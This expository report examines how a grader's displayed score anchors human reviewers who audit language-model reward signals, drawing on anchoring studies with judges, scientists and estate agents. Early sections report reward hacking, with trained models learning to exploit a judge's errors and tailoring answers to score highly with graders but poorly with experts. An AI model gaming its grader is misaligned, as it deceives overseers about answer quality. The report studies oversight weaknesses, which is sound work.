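# Anchoring of Human Reviewers on Scores Shown by Automated Graders

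## How a displayed score can pull a reviewer's rating

Anchoring is the shift of a person's numerical judgment toward a number they saw beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with estimates of quantities, prices and damages. It can also occur when people check an automated grader, a program (now often a language model) that scores pieces of work. Suppose a language model scores an answer to a medical question 9 out of 10. To check this score, an engineer rates the answer herself on the same scale, with the 9 still on the screen. She gives it a 7, but she would have given it a 6 if she hadn't seen the 9.

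### What a reward check is

The 9 matters because it is used to train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can often determine whether an answer is correct. No such rule exists for medical advice, so developers ask a language model for a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes the wording of one such request, which gives the grader the question, the answer and a list of quality criteria, and requires a whole number from 1 to 10.

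A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in ordinary marking. A model in training produces many answers, and if the grader overrates some of them, training reinforces those answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against seven language-model judges and found that the model learned to exploit the judge's errors in 12 of 36 runs.

Milder failures also occur. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one model under five judges with the same grading criteria. Its score on a health benchmark rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Answers also grew much longer under several judges. Under one, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from about 4% before training.

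In this report, a reward check means having people re-rate a sample of outputs to test whether the grader's rewards are right. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a training feature that the company is now phasing out, explains that a model that has learned to exploit its grader will score highly with the grader and poorly with human experts. The gap between the two scores is the warning sign, and a reviewer whose rating drifts toward the grader's score makes that gap smaller.

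Common software puts reviewers in the engineer's position. LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* describes how to correct scores in LangSmith, the company's tool for testing language-model applications. The reviewer clicks on the automated judge's score and types a different one if it seems wrong. The reviewer can also attach an explanation, which the software can then give to the judge as part of a worked example. A correction that stops short of the right score could therefore affect how the judge scores later work.

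The alternative is a blind rating, which the reviewer makes without seeing the grader's score. Lyu and colleagues used a blind audit by hand to test the rule-based checker they used as their standard of correctness. The audit agreed with the checker on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format. But these were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which leave a reviewer little room to be swayed, much less than rating the quality of medical advice from 1 to 10 does.

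### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, some of whom got 10 and others 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own best estimate of that percentage. Englich (2006) calls these two tasks the comparative and the absolute question in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in court.

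An anchor is a number that a person sees before making a numerical judgment. In this experiment, the anchor was the number from the wheel. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect:

anchoring index = (judgment under the high anchor − judgment under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

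For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. The index would be 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. Here, the answers to a factual question differed by roughly a third as much as the two meaningless numbers used as anchors.

The same calculation works for reward checks. Suppose two groups of reviewers rate the same answer, and the experimenter shows one group a score of 9 and the other a score of 4. If the groups' average ratings are 7.5 and 6, the index is 1.5 ÷ 5, or 0.3.

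Comparing two anchored groups doesn't show how far each anchor moved its group. If people who never saw the wheel would have guessed 35%, both groups moved by ten points, but if they would have guessed 45%, only the group with the low anchor moved. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman added a calibration group that estimated the same quantities without an anchor. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates so they could pool results from questions about different things. In a reward check, blind raters would be the calibration group.

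### Weight of advice

The anchoring index compares groups. Research on advice-taking follows one person through two judgments. The person makes a first estimate, sees someone else's number and then gives a final estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In a worked example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a person first says 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38. If the engineer had written down her 6 before she looked at the 9, her final 7 would give a weight of (7 − 6) ÷ (9 − 6), or 0.33.

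A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Some weights are negative, which means the person moved away from the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with an AI, interprets this as a sign of distrust.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. If the engineer's first rating and the grader's score are both 9, the denominator is 9 − 9 = 0. The formula measures how much of the distance between the two scores the person covered, and equal scores have no distance between them. This will happen often with a decent grader and a ten-point scale, and an analyst who drops those cases is left with only the answers on which reviewer and grader initially disagreed.

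Near-agreement is also a problem. A reviewer who starts at 8, sees a 9 and must answer in whole numbers has no option between staying at 8 (weight 0) and moving to 9 (weight 1), so a one-point change counts as fully adopting the advice. Researchers often clip weights that fall below 0 or above 1, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can hide how strong the effect is. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes estimating the weights by regression instead. This method treats the final rating as a weighted sum of the first rating and the advice, fitted across all items at once. No item needs its own ratio, so cases of exact agreement can stay in the data.

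The same average weight can also come from very different behaviour. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and only a compromise produces a value between 0 and 1. An average of 0.3 could mean that all reviewers move three tenths of the way toward the grader's score, or that 30% copy it and 70% ignore it. These are different problems for anyone running reward checks, because the copied ratings contain no human judgment of the answer.

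The weight of advice and the anchoring index agree if reviewers are randomly assigned to see the 9 or the 4 and each reviewer's final rating is *w* × (displayed score) + (1 − *w*) × (own first estimate), where *w* is the weight of advice. Random assignment gives the two groups the same first estimate on average, so subtracting one group's mean final rating from the other's cancels the first estimates and leaves *w* × (9 − 4). The anchoring index divides this difference by the distance between the anchors, which gives *w*.

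They agree only under that assumption, and the experiments behind them differ in when people commit to a figure, which could matter. People in advice studies commit before they see the other number, but people in anchoring studies usually don't, and neither does a reviewer who opens a record with the score already showing.

### Three reasons for moving toward a score

At least three explanations fit the engineer's move from 6 to 7, and they call for different remedies. The 9 may have affected her rating simply because it was a number in front of her. She may have taken it as evidence about the answer, since graders are often right. Or she may have looked less carefully because a score was already there.

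The wheel-of-fortune experiment isolates the effect of the number itself, because a spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations. Englich explains that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a product costs more or less than a certain amount implies that the price is near that amount, and a respondent may reasonably use that information. Random numbers remove this implication, and later experimenters had participants roll dice for the same reason. Psychologists still disagree about why random numbers affect judgments.

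*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) provides a sharper test. Its four experiments presented identical numbers either as arbitrary anchors or as advice and kept everything else the same. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but those numbers still shifted their final judgments. Confidence was related to how far people moved only when the number was presented as advice, which suggests that they moved toward the arbitrary numbers without regarding them as informative. On this evidence, a grader's score would still influence a reviewer who thought it worthless. The size of that influence could differ from what the experiments found, because the reviewer knows that the score, unlike an arbitrary number, is about the answer under review.

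Moving toward a displayed score can be reasonable, because the score is information. If the reviewer and the grader are each right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each by its reliability. The grader's weight is the variance of the reviewer's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If both are equally reliable, that is 0.5. If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the grader's have a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and a reviewer who started at 6 and saw a 9 should finish at 8.4. By that standard, the engineer who gave a 7 adjusted too little.

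In the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Jason Collins (2025) argues that relying on a number is not a bias if one has good reason to trust it, even when it sometimes leads to a wrong answer. He adds that in most prediction tasks, people move too little toward the machine's estimate. This argument is convincing when the aim is the best possible answer. It is weaker in a reward check, where a reviewer who trusts the grader is assuming the reliability that the check is meant to test. Even a grader that is accurate on ordinary answers may fail on those a model has learned in training to tailor to it.

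An experimenter can test whether people treat a number as information by keeping the number fixed and varying its stated source, for instance a machine or a human. If the label changes how far people's judgments move toward the number, beliefs about the source explain part of the movement. Hütter and Fiedler found no difference between a human and a computer source, but people may still have used the number as information if they thought the two sources equally good.

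People move further toward advice when its source is described as better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, reports that people moved 32% of the way toward advice when the description of its source suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The 16-point difference between low and high looks like a response to information about quality. The 32% is harder to interpret, since a poor adviser may still know something.

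A displayed score can lead to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer shown a score of 9 may skim the answer, see nothing alarming and leave the score as it is. A natural test is to compare people who see the machine's output with people who don't, on items where the machine is wrong. If people do worse on those items when they see the output, they are over-relying on it.

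Collins describes an experiment of this kind that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. Some worked alone, and others saw predictions from a statistical model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by withholding three useful facts about each student. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, but its real accuracy on the main task was around 60%. The people working alone were more accurate than any group that saw the model's predictions when the model was wrong, but markedly less accurate when it was right. Overall, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

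The comparison was slightly confounded because the groups had different amounts of time. People working alone had 25 seconds for each student, while one of the assisted groups had 18 and the others had a mixture of 10 and 25. Time seems to matter. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, workers who had 25 seconds rejected wrong predictions more often than workers who had less, as one would expect if haste cuts checking short, though Collins judges that result barely significant.

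Even a clean comparison between a shown and a hidden score would measure the combined effect of all three explanations. Workers who believed the 85% figure had a good reason to follow the model, and doing so would have led them to make mistakes on the items it got wrong, however carefully they looked. Pass-or-fail predictions make the explanations even harder to separate, because reviewers can only agree or disagree. Collins notes that such data cannot distinguish a person who starts from the machine's answer and adjusts from one who defers to it unless something looks clearly wrong. Ratings on a scale reveal somewhat more. A reviewer who changes her rating from 6 to 7 after seeing a 9 has evidently kept some of her own judgment. If she changes it to 9, she may have been persuaded or she may have stopped reading, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

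## Legal experts and sentencing demands they knew were random

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German lawyers to sentence an offender after seeing a number they knew was random. Unlike a grader's score, the number gave them no evidence about what they were judging. The lawyers had trained for this kind of judgment, whereas the people who watched the wheel of fortune had no special knowledge of the United Nations.

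### The random demand and the dice

At the end of a German trial, the prosecutor proposes a sentence, called the sentencing demand. One experiment used this demand as the anchor. The researchers recruited 39 judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, at a training conference. Each read a fictitious file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. According to Englich, the participants then saw a prosecutor's demand of either 3 or 9 months on probation. They read in the instructions that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

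Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers ran another version with dice. The 52 participants in this version were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal cases. Each rolled a pair of dice and wrote the total on the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded, so the total was always 3 or 9.

Two related experiments used more realistic sources for the number. In one, 23 judges and 19 prosecutors read a rape case in which a journalist phones during a recess and asks whether the sentence will be higher or lower than one year. For half of the participants, the figure was three years instead. In the other, published by Englich and Mussweiler in 2001, 16 trial judges read a rape case in which a first-year computer science student made the sentencing demand.

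The average sentences for the journalist's call come from *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014), an article by a US federal judge. The other averages come from The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a review on an Australian legal website.

| Source of the number | Participants | Anchors (months) | Average sentences (months) | Anchoring index |
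|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's demand, described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 | 4 and 6 | 0.33 |
| Prosecutor's demand, set by dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 | 5 and 8 | 0.50 |
| Journalist's question | 42 judges and prosecutors | 12 and 36 | 25.4 and 33.4 | 0.33 |
| Computer science student's demand | 16 trial judges | 12 and 34 | 28 and 35.75 | 0.35 |

For the dice, the index is (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3), or 0.50. The other three values are close to the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. The averages in the first two rows appear to be rounded to whole months, which matters because the anchors are only six months apart. The true difference in the dice experiment could be from 2 to 4 months, for an index of 0.33 to 0.67. For the demand described as random, the index could be from 0.17 to 0.50. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't show that rolling the dice had a stronger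 effect than reading that the number was random.

According to Englich's review, the people who rolled the dice were junior lawyers, but retellings often describe them as judges. Kahneman's version, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, does this, and Bennett quotes a sentence from the original paper saying that dice influenced experienced criminal judges. The evidence that a plainly random number sways experienced judges therefore comes mainly from the experiment with 39 people.

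### What the junior lawyers thought of the number

After choosing a sentence, the 52 participants in the dice experiment answered a yes-or-no question about whether the demand had been relevant to their decision, and 79% said it had not. The averages alone don't prove that the dice influenced these participants, because the other 21% could in principle have produced the whole difference.

A rough calculation suggests that the 21% are unlikely to account for the whole difference. If they were spread evenly over the two groups and the number influenced nobody else, their average sentences would have to differ by about 14 months (3 ÷ 0.21) to produce an overall difference of 3 months. That is impossible, because all the sentences fell between 1 and 12 months. Even if the true overall difference was only 2 months, theirs would have to be 9.5 months, almost the full range. Some of the people who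 called the number irrelevant therefore almost certainly shifted their sentences toward it.

It is harder to tell whether they noticed the number's influence. "Not relevant" could mean that the number had no influence or that it should have had none, so a lawyer could notice the effect of the 9, disapprove of it and still answer no. The question also came after they had chosen a sentence, so the answers don't show what they were thinking when they chose it. Englich suggests that some who answered yes had realised that the number had swayed them.

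Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked participants about influence more directly in an experiment that Bennett describes. Participants copied out pages of words or numbers, then estimated how many University of Virginia students would get cancer in the next forty years. Those who had copied five pages of numbers, all around 4,500, estimated 3,186 on average, while those who had copied only words estimated 1,645. Yet 86% said the numbers had not affected their answers.

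Englich also argues that people cannot detect this influence by introspection. Part of her evidence is an experiment in which numbers shown too briefly for people to see still shifted their estimates. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records two close, preregistered and highly powered attempts that found no sign of this effect. A reviewer might therefore be able to notice the influence of a score on her screen. But the dice experiment suggests that people's knowing a number is irrelevant isn't enough to stop it from influencing them.

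### How far the sentencing results can be trusted

The samples are small. An experiment with 39 people has only about 20 in each group. A reasonable guess for the standard deviation of the sentences within each group is 3 months, since they ranged from acquittal to 12 months. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would then be about 2 months plus or minus 1.9, and the index could be anything from almost 0 to about 0.65. Journals also tend to favour striking results, so small published experiments are likely to overstate an effect. These experiments are decent evidence that random demands influence lawyers, but they give a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

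They also lacked a group that saw no demand. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) review several of their own experiments with American judges in which some judges saw no number. These experiments allow a slightly different calculation, the difference between the anchored and unanchored averages as a share of the difference between the anchor and the unanchored average.

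In one experiment, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, and nearly all of them rejected it. They then awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who saw no motion awarded $1,249,000. The motion lowered the average award by $367,000, or 31% of the $1,174,000 gap between $1,249,000 and $75,000.

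The share was smaller among bankruptcy judges, who set a new interest rate for a loan. Some read that the original rate of 21% was legally irrelevant, and others read the same statement without the figure. According to The Law Project, the averages were 7.98% with the figure and 6.52% without it. The difference of 1.46 points is 0.10 of the 14.48 points between 6.52% and 21%. In a discrimination case, a plaintiff's remark that someone on a television court show had received $415,300 raised the median award from $6,250 to $50,000. This was an eightfold increase, but the share was only 0.11 because $415,300 is so far from $6,250.

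Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that judges could have found some information in these numbers. A high original interest rate, for example, may suggest a risky borrower. Of the experiments they review, they think only the one with dice tested a plainly irrelevant number, and they doubt that its participants took such a strange task seriously. People who don't take a task seriously may rely on whatever number is in front of them, so the effect could be smaller in a real courtroom.

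The case file was also fictitious, so the sentences had no real consequences. Rachlinski and colleagues report some evidence from real cases in Maryland, where mistakes on sentencing forms gave judges the wrong recommended sentence and influenced the sentences they imposed. Those judges had no reason to think the recommendations were wrong, so the finding provides little evidence about numbers people know are arbitrary. But their situation closely resembles that of a reviewer who sees a grader's mistaken score, and the finding suggests that anchoring also occurs in real cases.

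Another concern is that participants had to say whether the demand was too high, too low or just right, which made them consider it as a possible sentence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack think this step causes the effect because considering a 9-month sentence brings to mind facts that would justify it, and those facts then influence the final decision. They tested this in a further experiment with dice. After judging the demand and before choosing a sentence, participants sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory arguments. They recognised the incriminating ones faster after a high demand than after a low one.

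Support for this explanation, known as selective accessibility, has since weakened. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce an important finding from another paper by Mussweiler and Strack. This casts doubt on the explanation for why the lawyers' sentences shifted toward the random demands, but not on the shift itself. No one seems to have published an attempt to directly replicate the random-demand or dice experiment.

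The lawyers had to say whether the demand was too high, too low or about right, so the results are less relevant to someone who only glimpses a number. This limitation matters less for reward checks, because an engineer who audits a grader's score has to make the same judgment.

### Scientists rating papers they had cited

In a much larger experiment, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues showed scientists a number without asking them to compare it with anything. The scientists rated papers they had cited, some after typing in a numerical access code, and the code had no significant effect on their ratings. In the protocol for a second survey, *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (2023), Bornmann, Ganser and Silva suggested that respondents hadn't engaged with a number they only had to copy, so they added a question asking whether the paper's quality was higher or lower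 than the number shown.

Bornmann and Ganser (2025) published the results under the same title. A total of 12,041 scientists rated 4,704 highly cited papers on a scale from 1 to 100. Two groups received an access code, a random number from 1 to 99 unrelated to the paper. Two others saw the paper's true citation counts for its first three or five years. One group in each pair learned in advance that the study would use the number as an anchor. A fifth group saw no number.

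The arbitrary number had a small effect. Each additional point on the access code raised the rating by 0.098 points among scientists who hadn't been told about its purpose and by 0.071 among those who had. Because the codes and ratings used nearly the same scale, these figures can serve as anchoring indices. A code of 90 instead of 10 would raise the rating of a scientist who hadn't been told by about 8 points. The difference between 0.098 and 0.071 is well within the margin of error, so it isn't clear that telling people about the anchor helped.

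Citation counts had no statistically significant effect, with estimates of 0.035 without the explanation and 0.014 with it. This doesn't establish that scientists followed a random code and ignored real information. The analysis compared ratings of the same paper, for which the count could differ only between the three-year and five-year figures, so there was little variation. The 95% interval around the 0.035 estimate, roughly −0.01 to 0.08, includes effects almost as large as the code's. When the analysis didn't hold the paper constant, ratings rose with citation counts, which Bornmann and Ganser attribute to better papers being cited more often.

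The second survey found an effect, which fits the idea that people need to compare their judgment with a number before it influences them much. But the surveys also differed in other ways, including the choice of papers, so they don't isolate the effect of making that comparison. Wilson's experiment is also consistent with this idea, since copying five pages of numbers significantly raised estimates but copying one page did not.

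The scientists' indices of 0.07 and 0.10 are far below the lawyers' 0.33 and 0.50. Small samples may have inflated the lawyers' figures, and the scientists' may be unrepresentative because fewer than 3% of those invited took part. The anchors also differed in role, since even a random sentencing demand takes the place of a proposal that judges normally have to consider, whereas nobody presented the access code as a suggested rating. A grader's score is more like the demand in this respect.

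### Does expertise help?

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack report that neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect. In the experiment with 39 judges and prosecutors, the more experienced participants were as susceptible as the others and more confident in their sentences. But dividing 39 people by both experience and anchor leaves about ten in each group, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate benefit from experience.

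In one of the two experiments from 2001, the participants were 19 trial judges with about nine months' experience, according to the teaching site InThinking. Bennett reports that a prosecutor's high demand lengthened their sentences by more than 50%. In the other, the student's high demand lengthened the sentences of 16 judges with about 15 years' experience by 28%. The effect may have been smaller because these judges had more experience or because they gave less weight to a student than to a prosecutor, and comparing the two experiments doesn't show which.

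A 2005 study that Englich describes provides better evidence on confidence. Judges and prosecutors chose a sentence in a rape case after seeing the prosecutor's demand and a defence lawyer's recommendation. Those with experience of criminal cases moved about as far toward the prosecutor's demand as those without it, and they felt surer of their decisions. Confidence did not correlate with how strongly the demand influenced them. If the same is true of reviewers, asking them how sure they are won't identify the ones influenced by a grader's score.

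The same study found that an anchor can spread from one professional to another. The defence lawyers saw a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months before recommending a sentence. Those who saw 34 months recommended longer sentences for their own client, and none of them said they were trying to accommodate the prosecutor. Most of the prosecutor's influence on the judges came through the defence lawyers' figures. Similarly, a grader's score could anchor a second reviewer who sees only the first reviewer's rating.

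Rachlinski and colleagues take a more favourable view of experience, citing research suggesting that it reduces anchoring without eliminating it. The two views may be compatible if knowing roughly what the answer should be protects people from anchoring, since years on the bench don't necessarily teach a judge that. Judges who read the same shoplifting file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison, and nothing that happens later shows them which was right.

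The survey of scientists offers little support for even this version. Respondents who said they knew a paper well were influenced as much as those who knew only its main findings. In one of the four groups, the number had a stronger effect on scientists whose own research was close to the paper's topic, the opposite of what Bornmann and Ganser expected. That result was only just significant and came from one of several tests, so it may be due to chance.

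Estate agents do find out what houses sell for. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and study a ten-page information packet. The packets were identical except for the listing price, which ranged from $119,900 to $149,900. According to the averages Bennett reproduces, agents recommended a selling price of $117,745 when given the lowest listing price and $130,981 when given the highest. The $30,000 difference in listing price therefore produced a $13,236 difference in recommended price, an anchoring index of 0.44. Their other estimates, such as the lowest offer they would accept as the seller, give indices between 0.42 and 0.53. Students' estimates also moved toward the listing price.

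Raising the listing price from $119,900 to $129,900 increased the recommended selling price by about $10,000, but raising it another $20,000 added only about $3,000. Agents may have dismissed the higher prices as unrealistic, though with only dozens of participants the pattern could be noise. Only one agent in ten mentioned the listing price when asked for their three main considerations.

Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, later found that negotiators who knew the property market also often based their expectations on the asking price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 0.67 for agents in a field experiment. But a listing price, like a grader's score, usually carries some information, so these indices don't measure how much of the agents' movement toward it was a mistake.

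## The pooled evidence from fifty years of anchoring experiments

In the experiments on lawyers, scientists and estate agents, anchoring indices ranged from 0.07 to 0.67. Some numbers could influence people far more than others, or the wide range could come from small samples and luck. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, can help to tell these explanations apart. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (*Management Science*), Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

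### What an effect of 0.825 means

Anchoring experiments measure judgments in months, dollars, kilometres and percentages, so pooling their results requires a common unit, the standardized effect. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how much people who saw the same anchor differ. Schley and Weingarten used Hedges' *g*, a version with a slight correction for small samples. If judgments follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.825 puts the average person in the high-anchor group above about 80% of the low-anchor group. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

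Converting a standardized effect into an anchoring index requires the standard deviation of blind ratings and the gap between the scores shown to reviewers. Suppose blind ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one group of reviewers sees a score of 9 while another sees a 4. An effect of 0.825 would separate the groups' average ratings by 0.825 × 1.5, or 1.24 points. Dividing that by the 5-point gap between the scores gives an index of 0.25. The index would be 0.17 if the standard deviation were 1 point and 0.33 if it were 2 points. When reviewers mostly agree, the standard deviation is small, so a "large" effect can be less than a point on a ten-point scale.

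The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average effect. Schley and Weingarten estimate that about 94% of the variation among the results comes from real differences between the experiments and the rest from sampling error. An experiment in a new setting, such as a reward check, could find an effect well above or below 0.825 without contradicting the meta-analysis.

The other reason for caution is publication bias, journals' preference for striking results. Schley and Weingarten call the bias in this literature extensive but report that the effect remains large after they account for it. An earlier version of their work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported that corrections reduced the effect only slightly. Such corrections are estimates, because nobody knows how many failed experiments went unpublished. In a smaller meta-analysis of legal decisions, a correction removed about a third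 of the effect. The same reduction here would leave an effect of about 0.56, which is a reasonable pessimistic estimate.

### Numbers with weak effects

Schley and Weingarten's most relevant finding for reward checks is that anchoring is weaker, or absent, for some kinds of number. These include random numbers, such as the result of a dice roll, and incidental numbers, which people happen to see but don't compare with the thing they are judging. Anchoring is also weaker when the number comes from a different dimension, meaning that it measures something else. For example, an engineer rating an answer's quality might see that the grader took 9 seconds to run.

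This rules out the popular claim that any number biases anyone. The evidence for incidental numbers is especially poor. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that numbers in people's surroundings shifted their estimates, but a much larger replication of one of their studies found no effect. The weak result for random numbers also suggests that the lawyers' response to dice was unusually strong or that the small experiment overstated it. The scientists' indices of 0.07 and 0.10 for a random access code look more typical. Random numbers may still influence people, but they are a poor guide to how strongly a meaningful number will.

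However, comparisons between experiments can mislead, because experiments with random numbers may also differ from the others in their questions, their participants or the distance between their anchors. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses this problem with an experiment on 1,968 people that varied many of these features within one project. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

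Anchors had larger effects when they were more diagnostic, meaning they revealed more about the right answer, and when they were more extreme. Extremity would have this effect even if people always moved the same fraction of the way toward the anchor, since a more distant anchor would then produce a bigger shift. Cognitive load, or occupying people's minds with something else, increased anchoring, and debiasing reduced it. In the exploratory analyses, diagnosticity and extremity appeared to matter most.

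Several factors had little or no effect, including the anchor's precision, a page break between the anchor and the estimate, and telling people whether the true value was above or below the anchor. The page break resembles software that shows the grader's score on one screen and asks for the reviewer's rating on the next. This result suggests that hiding a score after a reviewer has seen it does little to reduce anchoring.

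Incentives also made little difference in the experiment, although the meta-analysis had linked them to weaker anchoring. The experiment is better evidence because it tested incentives directly, and its result matches that of the wheel-of-fortune study, in which paying for accuracy didn't help. Paying reviewers for accurate ratings is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The result is still more encouraging than those from the lawyers and the scientists.

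### Legal decisions and prices

The meta-analysis of legal decisions is smaller but closer to a reviewer's work, since its participants read a case and then gave a number. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were lawyers, judges or law students. They analysed comparisons of an anchor with no anchor separately from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one.

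| Studies or conditions | Anchor compared with no anchor | High anchor compared with low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Legally irrelevant number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number proposed by one side in the case | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Participants first compared their judgment with the anchor | 0.59 | 1.06 |
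| Participants only saw the anchor | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Scale with fixed limits | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Scale without limits | 0.54 | 1.07 |

These are standardized effects. The correction uses trim-and-fill, which checks for a shortage of small studies with weak results and estimates what the average would be with the missing studies included. It estimated that 14 results were missing for each type of comparison. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such methods work badly when the true effect varies between studies, as it does here.

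None of the differences between groups of studies in the table was statistically significant, so they can only support patterns found elsewhere. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both columns, which fits the idea that expertise helps a little. Irrelevant numbers had somewhat weaker effects than numbers proposed by one side. Three of the included studies varied relevance directly. In the one by Andreas Glöckner and Birte Englich, the effect of a high versus a low anchor was 0.74 for irrelevant numbers and 1.49 for relevant ones. In the one by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, it was 0.54 for meaningless numbers and 0.93 for meaningful ones. But each of these four figures comes from only 44 people, so the gaps could easily be due to chance.

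Scales with fixed limits did not reliably reduce anchoring. A reviewer limited to scores from 1 to 10 cannot give a wild answer, but she can still move toward the grader's score. The sum a plaintiff demands had an effect of 0.82 compared with no anchor, significantly larger than the effect of other anchors, and an effect of 1.20 when a high demand was compared with a low one. A plaintiff's demand is a proposed answer to the exact question the judge or jury must decide, although it comes from someone with an obvious interest in a high figure.

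Research on prices shows a similar pattern. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of the most people would pay for something or the least they would accept to sell it, and measured anchoring by the correlation between the anchor and the stated price. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies that made anchoring famous. Effects were larger when the anchor wasn't random and smaller when it was incompatible with the item. Financial incentives made no discernible difference. Experiments outside the laboratory found larger effects, which is evidence against the idea that anchoring arises mainly because participants don't take artificial tasks seriously.

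These averages are little help in identifying which individuals are most susceptible. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tasks measure a person's susceptibility very unreliably. Someone who seems resistant on one set of questions may not be on the next, so an organisation that tested its reviewers to keep those who resist anchors would probably be selecting more or less at random.

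### Four explanations and what they predict for a grader's score

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring. These explanations lead to different predictions about reward checks, particularly about whether a discredited grader would still influence reviewers and whether anchoring would also affect reviewers' written comments.

**Insufficient adjustment** is the oldest explanation of anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. In a later version by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, a person checks whether the anchor is plausible and, if it isn't, keeps moving away until they reach a plausible value. Suppose the engineer would consider any rating from 5 to 7 reasonable. If she starts from a score of 9, she rejects 9 and 8 and stops at 7. If she starts from 3, she rejects 3 and 4 and stops at 5.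 The anchoring index is (7 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3), or 0.33, even though she considered each number honestly.

This explanation predicts that anchoring will be strongest for answers whose quality is hard to judge, because the range of plausible ratings is wider. It also predicts that a reviewer will leave a score unchanged if it falls within her plausible range. A grader that consistently scored answers one point too high could then pass its reward check, because reviewers would agree with nearly every score. If adjustment takes time, hurried reviewers should also stay closer to the grader's score.

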